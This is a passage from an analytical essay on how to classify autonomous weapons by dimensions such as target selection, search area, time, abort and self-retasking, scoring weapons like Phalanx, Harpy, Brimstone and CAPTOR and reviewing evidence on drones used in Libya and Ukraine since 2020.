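The last row shows why "self-protection" is harder than navigation. A weapon can protect itself by swerving, releasing decoys or destroying whatever threatens it. The first two leave its targets unchanged, although a swerve could carry it over a village. Attacking the threat adds a new kind of target. That could fall within Türkiye's reading if the commander had authorised attacks on air-defence guns beforehand, but a general instruction to survive should not count as permission to attack anything that looks dangerous.

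Small changes can also add up. A weapon that enlarges its search box by 5% ten times ends with a box 63% larger. Any threshold should therefore apply to the difference between the current limits and those a person last approved, not to each change.

Learning during flight can have the same effect without changing any visible setting. Suppose the software updates its model of a tank with each object it accepts as one. After it wrongly accepts a tractor, the next tractor scores a little higher. The target label, box and timer stay the same, but the weapon now attacks things it would have ignored at launch. An analyst who checks only the mission settings would miss this, so the record should include whether the software can change itself in use.

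Whether a weapon can retask itself shows whether its limits hold, but the width of those limits has to be judged from the target class, the permitted area and the search time. A commander who authorises attacks on any military vehicle anywhere in a province leaves the weapon almost no limits to change. The weapon would easily satisfy the UN measure on mission parameters and still be open-ended, because a person removed the bounds in advance.

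### Swarms that reassign their targets

A swarm is a group of weapons that share information and divide the work among themselves. One common way to divide it resembles an auction. Each drone scores how well placed it is to attack each target, based on its distance, remaining battery and warhead, and shares its scores with the others. The drone with the best score for a target takes it. If a drone crashes or hits its target, the remaining drones repeat the process.

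Individual drones in such a swarm change targets all the time. If a commander sends eight drones against a column of twelve vehicles she has identified, a drone that switches from the third vehicle to the seventh is still carrying out the attack she ordered. On the chair's reading of a "specific group of targets", the swarm as a whole is making a group attack, so switching targets within the column doesn't make the attack less bounded. But if one drone spots a second column two kilometres away and the swarm sends half its members there, the swarm has retasked itself. The analyst should compare all the strikes the swarm could make with those the commander authorised, rather than judge by one drone's movements.

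Sharing targets also spreads mistakes. When drones search separately, a tractor that one of them mistakes for a target draws one strike. In a swarm, the false target can enter the shared list, and a drone that never saw the tractor may attack it if the first one misses. Swarms can reduce such errors by requiring two drones to recognise an object from different angles, but if both run the same software, they may make the same mistake.

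Aborting is also harder when many drones attack at once. If eight drones lock on together under the conditions of the worked example, an operator who needs 8 seconds for each can stop only one before the link fails at 10 seconds. If the link lasted until impact at 25 seconds, the operator would send the third command when that drone was 40 m from its target, which is probably too late. A single command that stops every drone is faster, but operators may hesitate to send it because it also calls off the strikes on legitimate targets.

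Reassignment can even undo an abort. Suppose an operator sees an ambulance in the column and cancels the attack of the drone heading for it. The swarm's software then finds a target with no drone assigned and reopens the bidding, and a second drone takes over. To prevent this, the command has to remove the ambulance from the shared target list as well as turn the first drone away. If jamming splits the swarm, however, the drones that missed the command may still have the old list, and their software may treat the other drones' silence as a sign that they have crashed and that their targets are free.

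## Combining the dimensions into one classification

A buried mine is tightly bounded in area but open-ended in time. Most weapons are uneven in this way, though less extremely. Governments and buyers still expect one answer when they ask how autonomous a weapon is, and that answer is usually a level on an ordered scale.

### Levels of human control

Sharkey's five levels of human control form such a ladder. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a slightly modified version in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a report for the committee that Sharkey chairs.

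| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| L2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack |
| L4 | Software selects and attacks, while a supervisor can override it |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks in line with goals set at planning or activation, with no further human involvement |

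A ladder is practical because a treaty can refer to a specific level and an officer can learn all five levels. It also reflects the reasons for wanting human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini identify three purposes for that control: to stop a malfunction before it harms civilians, to ensure that someone can answer for a breach of the law, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives and property. At each step down the ladder, the person is less able to fulfill these purposes.

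Sharkey uses the ladder to judge which weapons are acceptable, and he rejects L3, L4 and L5 for every weapon. Even L2 worries him if the software ranks its suggestions, because a hurried operator will tend to accept the top one. He objects to L4 partly because the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes, while humanitarian law presumes that civilians are protected.

Amoroso and Tamburrini think a single threshold for human control is too strict because it would outlaw the guns that shoot down incoming shells, which few people had considered unlawful. They find the Dutch government's approach too lax because it counts commanders' planning before launch as sufficient control. That planning may be enough for a building already marked on a map, but it works badly for a weapon that loiters in search of targets, since the conditions that justified launching it can change while it searches.

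### Rules that depend on the mission

Their solution keeps the levels but lets the required level vary. The "if" part of each rule covers what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part sets the minimum level of human control.

| If | Then a person must at least |
|---|---|
| No exception applies | Choose among the software's suggestions (L2) |
| Planners have already chosen and located the targets | Approve each attack after checking that nothing important has changed (L3) |
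| The weapon operates where there are no civilians, such as a desert or the high seas | Approve each attack after checking for wounded or surrendering soldiers (L3) |
| The weapon only defends an occupied place or vehicle against incoming fire | Supervise and be able to override it (L4) |
| The weapon loiters, learns or swarms | Have a strong reason before going below L1 or L2 |

They consider L5 unacceptable, except possibly when the limits on area and time are so strict that every targeting decision can reliably be traced to the operator. Otherwise, they reject "boxed autonomy", the idea that people control a weapon sufficiently by confining where and when it operates.

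These rules classify uneven weapons better than the ladder alone does, but they depend on boundaries that are hard to draw. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that a weapon's use largely determines whether it is offensive or defensive, although a gun fixed in one place is more likely to be defensive. A defensive purpose also doesn't guarantee safety. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft.

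Another difficulty is that the level can depend on whether an analyst grades one missile or the whole attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss the group attack described earlier, in which a salvo of missiles attacks a line of tanks that a person has identified. The missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Each missile, taken alone, seems to be at L5 because it picks its own tank. Amoroso and Tamburrini place the salvo at L1 because the operator defined the mission so closely that the choice of targets is the operator's.

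### The case against levels

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. The task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies on the subject, and it argued that levels are counter-productive because they focus attention on the computer instead of on how the computer and its operator work together. Levels also wrongly imply that a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission. A system can be at more than one level at once, because people may perform some functions while software performs others. For example, a drone might steer itself and manage its own battery while a person approves every strike.

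The task force proposed that designers ask three questions about each system: whom the autonomy serves, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander; how the division of work changes between the start and end of a mission; and what the design gives up. Software tuned to familiar situations becomes more precise there but more brittle elsewhere. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) presented the recommendation to industry three years later.

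This criticism is strongest for engineers. The task force's job was to help the Pentagon make more use of autonomy, and a design team can divide up functions without drawing a line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons, but a treaty has to draw that line. The levels that Amoroso and Tamburrini use also cover only the choice of target and the attack, so a drone's ability to steer itself doesn't affect its level. But the objection about mission phases still applies, because a drone that loses its locked target and searches for another moves from L1 to L5 in a few seconds.

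The task force still used a single scale, but without steps. It described autonomy as a continuum from complete human control of all decisions to high-level supervision of a computer that performs many functions.

Lundgren and Wood would instead start with a broad definition and add details as a rule or debate requires. An analyst might specify a weapon with a given level of autonomy in certain functions, used against either people or objects. Lundgren and Wood argue that software that tracks a target a person has identified raises fewer concerns than software that finds the target and hands it to a person to track. Assigning a single level of autonomy to the whole weapon could hide this difference. They quote Dubber, who holds that each combination of domain, function, level of command and phase of conflict has its own profile of control, error, reversibility and moral risk.

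This method describes weapons well but doesn't rank them. It also lets whoever writes the definition decide what "level" means, so two ministries could use the same template and still disagree about whether a weapon is at level 2 or level 4.

### If only the choice of target matters

A more radical objection is that the only dimension that matters morally is whether a person selects the target. On this view, there is nothing to combine, because limiting the area or duration of the search cannot make up for the absence of a human choice.

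The ICRC (2018) offers some support. It argued that the ethical considerations most relevant to policy, human agency first among them, apply in war and peace alike and to simple weapons as well as sophisticated ones. But it also asks governments to limit area, duration and types of target, so it does not hold that only selection matters. Amoroso and Tamburrini's argument from human dignity would reserve decisions about people's lives for people, whatever the size of the search area. Their other two arguments, about preventing unlawful harm and assigning responsibility, allow the other dimensions to matter too.

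The British Brimstone missile is a good test of this view. In one mode it searches a "kill box" chosen by the operator and attacks targets it finds there. It cannot loiter, so firing it into an empty box wastes it. Amoroso and Tamburrini call it a borderline case but would not exempt it from their default of L1 or L2, because the missile makes the final choice of target without a human decision. They report that an earlier version, which had only this mode, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

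This shows that a military user sometimes insisted that a person choose the target even though the weapon's area and time were tightly limited. It doesn't show that target selection is all that matters, because British forces in Afghanistan were fighting insurgents among civilians, and the rules may have reflected a fear of hitting the wrong vehicle. The same missile fired at a tank column in open desert might have caused less concern.

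The moral argument also needs to explain what a human choice adds. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, note that critics have struggled to say why it should matter greatly whether a machine or a human kills a combatant. They ask whether the usual concerns apply equally to long-range weapons that people guide. A crew that fires a cruise missile at a barracks chooses the building but knows nothing about the soldiers inside. When a ship's gun destroys an incoming missile, nobody's life depends on which missile it picks. Target selection may deserve the most weight, but these cases suggest that the other dimensions should count too.

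### A worked grid

The illustrative grid below scores six dimensions from 0 (tightly bounded) to 3 (open). No army, court or treaty uses it.

| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target selection | A person picks the object | A person picks a specific group, or can realistically refuse each object | The weapon picks objects of a kind that people have set | The weapon also picks the kinds |
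| Class breadth | One kind of military object, with almost no civilian look-alikes | Several kinds of military object, with few look-alikes | Mostly objects that are military only by use | Any person, or anything that moves |
| Area | One spot, or the launcher's surroundings | A box that people can survey beforehand | A district too large to survey fully | Nothing but range limits it |
| Time | Under ten minutes | Up to an hour | Several hours | Days or longer |
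| Abort | A person can stop the attack until just before impact | A person can stop it only part of the time | Only an automatic cut-off can stop it | Nothing can stop it |
| Retasking | The weapon keeps to one target or task | It can switch targets within limits that people have set | It can change one of those limits | It can give itself new targets, areas and tasks |

The next table shows scores for four older weapons based on these anchors, each in one mode. An asterisk marks a score that depends on an assumption about the weapon's design or use.

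| Weapon and mode | Selection | Class | Area | Time | Abort | Retasking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, firing automatically | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2* | 1 | 1* |
| Harpy, hunting radars | 2 | 1* | 2* | 2* | 2* | 1* |
| Brimstone, searching a box | 2 | 1* | 1 | 0 | 2* | 0* |
| CAPTOR, moored and active | 2* | 0* | 1* | 3* | 2* | 0* |

Amoroso and Tamburrini treat Phalanx as an L4 weapon, which gives it 2 for selection. It scores 1 for abort because a missile may arrive too quickly for the supervisor to prevent a mistake. They describe its usual role as protecting occupied sites or vehicles from incoming shells and rockets, which supports the scores for class and area. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) add in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that militaries intend such defences to fire autonomously only when people would have too little time to respond. The score for time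 assumes that a crew leaves the gun in automatic mode for several hours in dangerous waters, and the score for retasking assumes that the gun turns from one missile to the next.

Amoroso and Tamburrini give the Harpy NG, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, as a well-known example of a loitering munition. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that loitering weapons were the only type of offensive weapon known to be able to find and attack targets autonomously. People decide in advance how long and where such weapons loiter and which category of target they attack. This supports a score of 2 for selection. The other scores assume that a crew sends the Harpy to spend a few hours searching a district for several types of radar. They also assume that nobody can recall it, that it destroys itself if it finds nothing, and that it can turn to another radar if the first goes silent.

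Brimstone scores 2 for selection, 1 for area and 0 for time, based on what Amoroso and Tamburrini write about its kill box and lack of loitering. The remaining scores assume that the missile searches for several kinds of armoured vehicle, destroys itself if it finds none, and cannot be recalled.

All six scores for CAPTOR rest on its basic design as a moored mine that attacks submarines with a homing torpedo. Its target class is narrow because few civilian vessels sound like a military submarine. Its area is the water the torpedo can reach. The 3 for time rests on the assumption that the mine stays active for days or longer, as naval mines generally do, and the 2 for abort on the assumption that it eventually switches itself off. In all, 16 of the 24 scores rest on assumptions that someone with the manuals could correct.

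A weapon's classification depends as much on its settings as on its model. If Harpy's crew confined it to a small surveyed area for under ten minutes, its area score would fall to 1 and its time score to 0. If a person selected Brimstone's target by laser, the missile's selection and area scores would fall to 0.

### Three ways to get one number

The simplest way to combine the scores is to add them. Taking the highest score instead classifies a weapon by its most open-ended dimension, while taking the lowest classifies it by its most bounded one.

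| Weapon | Sum | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| CAPTOR | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Phalanx | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Brimstone | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Summing the scores makes Harpy the most open, followed by CAPTOR, Phalanx and Brimstone. Using the highest score makes CAPTOR the most open, with the other three tied. Using the lowest score makes Harpy the most open again, with CAPTOR tied for the most tightly bounded. The CAPTOR mine therefore ranks first, second or joint last depending on how the scores are combined.

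If we add the scores, a tight limit on one dimension makes up for a loose one on another at a fixed rate. Suppose a navy changed CAPTOR to attack all kinds of ships, which would raise its class score from 0 to 2, and switched it off after an hour, which would cut its time score from 3 to 1. The sum would still be 8. Yet in a busy strait the modified mine might sink a ferry within the hour, while the original might lie for months without reacting to a civilian vessel.

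The sum also treats the scores as quantities, although they only rank the categories within each dimension. The step from several hours to days or longer may not be the same size as the step from ten minutes to an hour. If the top category for time counted as 6 instead of 3, the order of the categories would stay the same, but CAPTOR's total would rise to 11 and overtake Harpy's. Weighting the dimensions can also change the ranking. Phalanx scores one point more than Brimstone, but if abort counted three times as much as the other dimensions, Brimstone would have 10 points and Phalanx 9.

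There is no agreed set of weights for the dimensions. *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Musco Eklund, 2020) compares definitions of human control from states and civil society and finds seven recurring elements, including predictability, understanding of the environment and the ability to intervene. It also finds that the main participants in the debate disagree about whether operators must always be able to cancel an operation, so anyone who triples the weight of the ability to abort is taking a side.

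Taking the highest score assumes that a tight limit never makes up for a loose one. This suits legal duties, because a commander who has carefully verified a target must still cancel the attack if circumstances change. But tightening any dimension except the loosest leaves the score unchanged. If a navy shortened the range of CAPTOR's torpedo to 100 m, the mine would still score 3 because of its score on time. The rule also gives Phalanx the same score as Harpy, since both select their own targets. This comes close to what Musco Eklund warns against, which is a concept of human control that contradicts the use of existing weapons few people object to.

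Classifying a weapon by its lowest score assumes that one tight limit is enough. This is sometimes true of harm to civilians. If a weapon cannot leave an empty stretch of desert, how long it searches makes little difference to civilians elsewhere. But the tight limit has to be relevant to the danger. CAPTOR's 0 for retasking means only that it keeps to the task of attacking submarines, which does not protect a friendly submarine that passes by. The rule would also reward manufacturers for the cheapest restriction, since they could give any weapon a score of 0 by removing its ability to change targets and leaving everything else open.

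The results for the highest and lowest scores each depend on very little evidence. If CAPTOR stayed active for only a few hours, all four weapons would have a highest score of 2. If Harpy had a slightly narrower target class, all four would have a lowest score of 0.

The right rule depends partly on what the classification is for. The drone described earlier would meet an average of four civilian look-alikes in a two-hour search. If a narrower target profile made look-alikes 100 times rarer, the average would fall to 0.04. The narrower profile would then make up for the long search, and by much more than adding scores would suggest. But if the aim is for a person to judge each attack, the narrower profile doesn't help, because nobody judges the individual target in either case.

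### Comparing weapons without a total

Some comparisons don't require weighing one dimension against another. A weapon that is at least as tightly bounded as another on every dimension, and more tightly bounded on at least one, is more tightly bounded overall.

Two of the six pairs pass this test. Phalanx matches Harpy on selection, class, time and retasking, and is tighter on area and abort. Brimstone matches Harpy on selection, class and abort, and is tighter on area, time and retasking. A reasonable ranking should therefore not place Harpy below either of them.

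The other four pairs are undecided. CAPTOR has a narrower target class than Harpy, Phalanx or Brimstone, but it stays active for longer than any of them. Phalanx covers less area than Brimstone but searches for longer. An analyst who ranks any of these pairs is judging which limit matters more, and should state that judgement.

Even the two clear results depend on how people use the weapons. If a crew could recall Harpy until just before impact, its abort score would be 0, and the comparison with Phalanx would become undecided. Readers can see this in a profile that lists every dimension separately, but not in a single total.

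An analyst can still use a profile to apply a rule. A government might ban any weapon that scores 3 on class breadth, or 2 or more on both area and abort. This resembles Amoroso and Tamburrini's approach because it sets conditions without ranking all weapons on a single scale. Of the four weapons in the grid, only Harpy would break this rule, and it would comply if it flew a shorter mission over a surveyed box.

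### Should the purpose of the mission be a separate dimension?

The six dimensions do not cover who decides that a mission should take place, and there is a reasonable case for adding this as a seventh. Suppose a ship's gun fires only at fast objects close by, stays on for five minutes at a time and lets a sailor override it. It would score low on almost every dimension. But if its software decides when to switch it on, the gun could shoot down a foreign aircraft in peacetime, and perhaps start a war, without breaking its limits on area, time or target.

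Phillips (2021) raises this concern in *The Automation of Authority*. He notes that most of the debate is about whether autonomous weapons can follow the rules that apply once fighting has begun, and that fewer writers have asked whether a machine that enters a conflict without human oversight could meet the requirements for starting hostilities. The grid would not cover that question, which is separate from whether the machine can recognise a tank.

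Some definitions centre on purpose. In 2017 the British defence ministry defined an autonomous system as one capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Such a system would work out for itself how to achieve what its commander wanted. A House of Lords committee called the definition out of step with international usage, as Amoroso and Tamburrini note, and the ministry replaced it with a less strict one in 2022. Lundgren and Wood object that the earlier version covered so few machines that the government could say it had no fully autonomous weapons. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow describes an even stricter possible definition, which would count a weapon as autonomous only if it were morally autonomous.

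This history is a good reason not to use purpose as the test of whether a weapon is autonomous. A separate purpose dimension would not have the same effect, since a weapon that scored 0 on it would keep its other scores. But it would do little to distinguish existing weapons. Under Lundgren and Wood's basic definition of an autonomous system, a human deployer sets the system's goal, task or mission. Even at L5 on Amoroso and Tamburrini's ladder, the weapon follows goals that someone defined at planning or activation. All four weapons in the grid would therefore score 0.

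Adding those zeros would not change the sums or the highest scores. It would reduce Harpy's lowest score from 1 to 0, so all four weapons would tie under the lowest-score rule. Purpose would then count as a tight limit for every weapon that a person launches, however loosely that person had limited it.

Scoring purpose by how specific it is would also count the weapon's freedom to choose targets twice. "Destroy this bridge" names a target, but "Stop supplies reaching the northern front" leaves the weapon to choose the kinds of target, which the grid already records as a 3 for target selection. Two yes-or-no questions would add more than another score from 0 to 3. The first is whether a person decided to start the mission, and the second is whether the weapon can replace the aim it was given.

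### When a commander gives only a purpose

Suppose a commander orders a group of armed drones to stop supplies from reaching the northern front this month. The drones choose which kinds of objects to attack and can strike anything that moves. They can search as far as their range allows, extend their own mission and ignore any order to stop. They score 3 on all six dimensions, but a person has set their purpose.

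The best argument that these drones are still bounded draws on mission command, in which a commander states a purpose, a method and a desired end state, and subordinates use their own initiative to achieve this intent. A captain told to hold a valley, for example, may choose where to put her guns and still be under command. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending mission command to machines. It argues that constant human control becomes a weakness when an enemy can cut the communications link, and that a machine could act freely within the bounds of its commander's intent. It also stresses that responsibility does not disappear, because people make a chain of decisions before any such system is deployed.

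The comparison with the captain is weaker than it looks. Mission command depends on trust between commander and subordinate. In their comparison of its principles, Hepworth and colleagues include an earlier assessment that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and that intent and disciplined initiative apply only in some circumstances. They acknowledge that complex surroundings make a machine more likely to misread its instructions or exceed its bounds. The captain also has legal duties of her own. If the quickest way to hold the valley were to shell a village, she would be expected to refuse, and a court could punish her if she did not.

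In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use, a commander's intent often includes constraints and limitations as well as a purpose. If the commander in the example also told the drones to attack only military fuel lorries, on one road, for the next three hours, and their software enforced those orders, they would be much more tightly bounded. But the grid would already show the difference, because their scores for selection, class, area and time would fall. The purpose would be the same, so the tighter limits would come from the extra instructions.

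An order that gives drones only a purpose defines success but not which strikes are allowed. If soldiers sometimes borrowed ambulances, destroying an ambulance depot might slow the enemy's supplies, and nothing in the order would rule it out. The commander remains answerable for sending the drones, but could not have assessed most of their possible attacks beforehand. The drones are therefore open-ended, even though a person chose their purpose.

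## Where weapons used since 2020 sit on the dimensions

The drones in the last example, which score 3 on every dimension, are imaginary. Weapons that armies have used since 2020 are harder to place because public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack, as Anews noted after the November 2026 talks.

The table places nine weapons, each in one reported mode. The letter after an entry shows the best evidence for it: H for investigators' examination of captured hardware, O for a statement by the government using the weapon, M for a claim by the maker, and P for reports by journalists, analysts or UN investigators. All the H findings come from Ukrainian investigators examining Russian drones, so they represent one side of a war.

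| Weapon and reported use | Who picks the object | Target class | Search area | Search time | Abort after launch | Self-retasking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | The weapon, reported but not shown (P) | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Ukrainian drones with lock-on modules | The pilot (O) | Whatever the pilot picks (P) | About the last 500 m (P) | Seconds (P) | Until the link fails (P) | Not known |
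| Lancet, upgraded version | The operator, probably (P) | Many types of military equipment (P) | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Geran with a camera seeker | The operator (P) | Not known | Final phase of flight (P) | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| V2U, since 2025 | The weapon (H) | Not known | Not known | Not known | None in late-2025 variants (H) | Not known |
| Molniya without an antenna, Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | The weapon, at a site people chose (H) | Propane tanks, probably (H) | One petrol station (P) | Not known | None (H) | Not known |
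| Ukrainian "Terminator mode" quadcopters, 2024 | The weapon (M) | Everything they met (P) | Not known | Not known | None (M) | Not known |
| Ukrainian test drone, Crimea | The weapon (O) | Not known | Not known | Not known | None by radio (O) | Not known |
| Ukrainian AI gun turret, 2026 | Not known | Drones (O) | The gun's range (O) | Not known | Not known | Not known |

Of the 54 entries, 31 are "not known", including every entry for self-retasking and all but one for search time. Footage of a strike doesn't show when the weapon began to search, and outside observers can't see when software changes its own limits.

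### What the UN panel reported about Libya

In March 2020 the forces of Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, went on the offensive against those of Khalifa Haftar, who held the east of the country. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), in a report on breaches of the arms embargo, described Haftar's convoys and retreating fighters as "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone with four rotors. The panel said crews had programmed the autonomous systems to attack without needing a data link to an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

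The panel had good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya. Its table of embargo violations lists a transfer by Turkey, which it identified on 27 May 2020. The panel's evidence for what the drone did there is much weaker. The two paragraphs give no date, place or victim for any strike. Since the panel wrote that armed drones "or" autonomous weapons attacked the convoys, a piloted aircraft such as the Turkish-supplied Bayraktar TB2 could have carried out any given attack. The phrase "without requiring data connectivity" means that the weapon can work without a link, but crews may still have used one. KPBS (2021) reported that the Kargu-2 can fly under manual control as well as autonomously.

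The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that the panel did not state for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. The panel's closest remark, about "significant casualties", refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. The timing is also unclear. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* suggested the attacks may have taken place in March 2020, but the panel gave a date only for its identification of the transfer, which came two months later.

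The embargo table also lists a Harpy, an Israeli radar-hunting munition, identified on 6 April 2020. The panel credited armed drones and autonomous weapons together with defeating the Pantsirs. Because Pantsirs carry radars, a Harpy would suit that task better than a small quadcopter. But the panel recorded only a transfer of the Harpy, not a launch. If a weapon did choose its own targets in Libya, the published account doesn't establish which one.

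### Drones that finish an attack a person began

Ordinary attacks in Ukraine involve less autonomy. The software supplies only terminal guidance, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy and both armies use routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. In November 2025, for example, a small Ukrainian drone lost contact with its pilot and steered itself into what was probably a Russian tank. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, describes the strike in Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) and says the pilot had already chosen the target.

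Ukraine adds this ability through small modules that fit onto existing drones. One of them, the TFL-1, guides the drone over the last 500 m. Its Ukrainian maker, The Fourth Law, claims that it costs from $150, adds 10% to 20% to the price of a drone and raises hit rates two to five times. On those figures, each hit costs 22% to 60% of what it did before. Even if the firm exaggerates, an army short of drones and pilots has a strong reason to buy the module.

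In October 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that the government wanted machine vision on "100%" of frontline drones, according to Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*. His priority at the time was to get a drone to its target after the link failed. In September 2026 the defence ministry announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Hindustan Times gives no starting figure, so the number of strikes is unclear, and a pilot presumably chose the target in most of them.

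The ministry's own tests that month make that less certain. Each drone had to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away, lock onto it and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. The ministry said that a human decides whether to use the technology, but that decision may not include choosing which vehicle to attack. If the pilot confirmed the object that the software had marked, a person selected the target. If the pilot only switched the software on, the drone carried out a class attack over a few hundred metres of ground. The public description fits both cases, and the table's entry for these drones assumes the more usual one.

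Russia's Lancet loitering munition has had machine vision since mid to late 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Its manufacturer, ZALA Aero, appears to have retrained the recognition software since then on more and better pictures. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the upgraded Lancet can aim at specific weak points on many types of equipment, including Western models, and locks on better in poor visibility. The software's choice is therefore limited to which part of a vehicle to hit.

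CSIS doesn't say whether an operator must first choose the vehicle. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that both armies have used machine vision at scale only after an operator has picked the target, so the entry is "the operator, probably".

The Geran, a long-range Russian drone based on Iran's Shahed-136, originally flew to a point fixed before launch. Some now carry a seeker that steers the last phase of flight after an operator has selected a target. These drones no longer depend on accurate coordinates and can hit a target that has moved, which loosens one limit on them. Another limit is tighter, because a person now chooses the target closer to impact.

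### The V2U

Of the Russian drones, the V2U, which appeared by early 2025, has the best evidence of independent target selection in regular combat use. Ukrainian analysts who dismantled recovered drones found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer sold for robotics that can run image-recognition software on board. The drone navigates visually, using stored photographs of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

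The V2U's computer alone would prove little, but two other kinds of evidence led CSIS to judge that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. The recovered drones lacked the communication parts an operator would need to control them. In combat, Ukrainians also saw V2Us fly where radio and satellite signals were jammed, select targets independently and act in groups, apparently recognising one another by markings on their airframes. CSIS checked its findings against more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, but relied on Ukrainian engineers to examine the wreckage.

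Other reports mention an Intel wireless adapter among the V2U's parts, which seems to conflict with the missing link. McAuliffe writes that variants recovered in late 2025 no longer contained external communications systems, which implies that earlier ones did and probably explains the conflict. The adapter could also have been used to load missions before launch. Either way, the V2U seems to have lost its link to an operator between versions, so its abort score may differ among weapons with the same name.

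Its target class, search area and search time remain unknown.

Analysts could easily overrate hardware such as the Jetson Orin. In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence reported the module in Russia's S-71M cruise missile, according to The Insider, and air-defence units in the Sumy region brought down another drone that carries one, the MS001. These weapons might use the computer to select targets, follow terrain or steer onto a point that a person has chosen. Until someone reads the software, they belong with the weapons whose mode is unknown outside the Russian military.

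### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Investigators could read the software after an attack on Zaporizhzhia, a city 14 km from the front. On 6 July 2026, about six Russian Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station in the city. The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing drone that began as a garage project by Russian volunteers before the state paid for mass production. One drone hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering beside it, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men.

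Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported the findings of the Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic team who examined the debris. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator, and none was transmitting. The onboard Jetson Orin was not encrypted, so the specialists could see the stored terrain pictures and the code specifying which objects to recognise and attack. From this they concluded that operators had programmed a route to the petrol station and that the software chose its exact target on arrival, most likely the propane tanks.

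This is the best-documented case of a weapon choosing its own target in these wars, but the evidence has gaps. Kramer's newspaper photographed the computers in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza noted that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The Ukrainian team says the fatal drone matched the others, and the drones' flight in one group and the absence of radio signals support this. The drone never reached the station, so its point of impact can't confirm what it was aiming at.

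Accounts also differ over what the operators chose. Hindustan Times writes that they sent the drone to an area without designating a target, which would make this a class attack. McAuliffe calls the attack a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting because people selected the station as the target area and software picked the final aim point. If the station itself was the target, the drone did roughly what the Lancet does when it aims for a weak point on a tank.

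The two accounts differ in what the drone would have done if a lorry carrying gas cylinders had been parked outside the flats next door. A drone homing on a stored image of that station would have ignored the lorry, while one trained to recognise propane tanks and strike them might have attacked it. The officials described the code as a list of object types, which fits the second account better, so the table lists the weapon as choosing the target. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert whom Kramer interviewed, called the drone a preprogrammed tool "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects", which could also fit the first account.

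The search area was tiny if the drone was searching only one petrol station. Nobody has reported whether the software enforced that limit or whether the drone would have searched elsewhere if it had found no tanks. The target class was also narrow, because propane tanks look much alike. But almost all of them are civilian, so better recognition would make such attacks more accurate without making them more lawful. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has aimed its test drones at fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres.

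The deaths may have had little to do with target selection. According to The Insider's summary, the drone failed to get around a building near the station, so the error was probably in its flying. A pilot might have made the same mistake, but a pilot who saw people running beside the wall could have tried to turn away. This drone had no antenna, so nobody could steer it away.

A Molniya with no control antenna had already hit a target in Ukraine, according to BlackSeaNews' *Дрони "Молнія" почали атакувати об’єкти без антени управління* (2026), a Ukrainian-language item published five days earlier. Ukraine dates the Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia to May. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that the July strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths. CSIS's own paper mentions civilian casualties from the V2U, which can be consistent with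 her statement because casualties include the injured.

### Ukraine's own tests

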